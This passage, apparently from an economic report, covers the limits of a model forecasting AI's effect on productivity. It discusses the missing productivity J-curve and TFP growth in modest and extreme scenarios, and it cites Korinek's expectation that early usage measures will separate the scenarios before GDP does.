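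The model leaves out the cost of redesigning work and the uncounted assets that firms build while doing it. It therefore has no productivity J-curve, and its figures could differ from what statisticians would report. In the modest scenario, AI raises TFP growth from 1.0 to 1.2 percent a year by 2030. By the J-curve formula, uncounted investment worth 1 percent of output, growing 20 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, would hide the entire 0.2-point increase. The same error would be small compared with the 7.3 percent TFP growth in the extreme scenario.

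Other omissions could make the forecasts too low. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics. In its forecasts, better research adds little by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical work. More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But almost all of the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027, and other economic shocks could obscure early signs. Measures of how much work people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP does, since all three start from the same low level of use.
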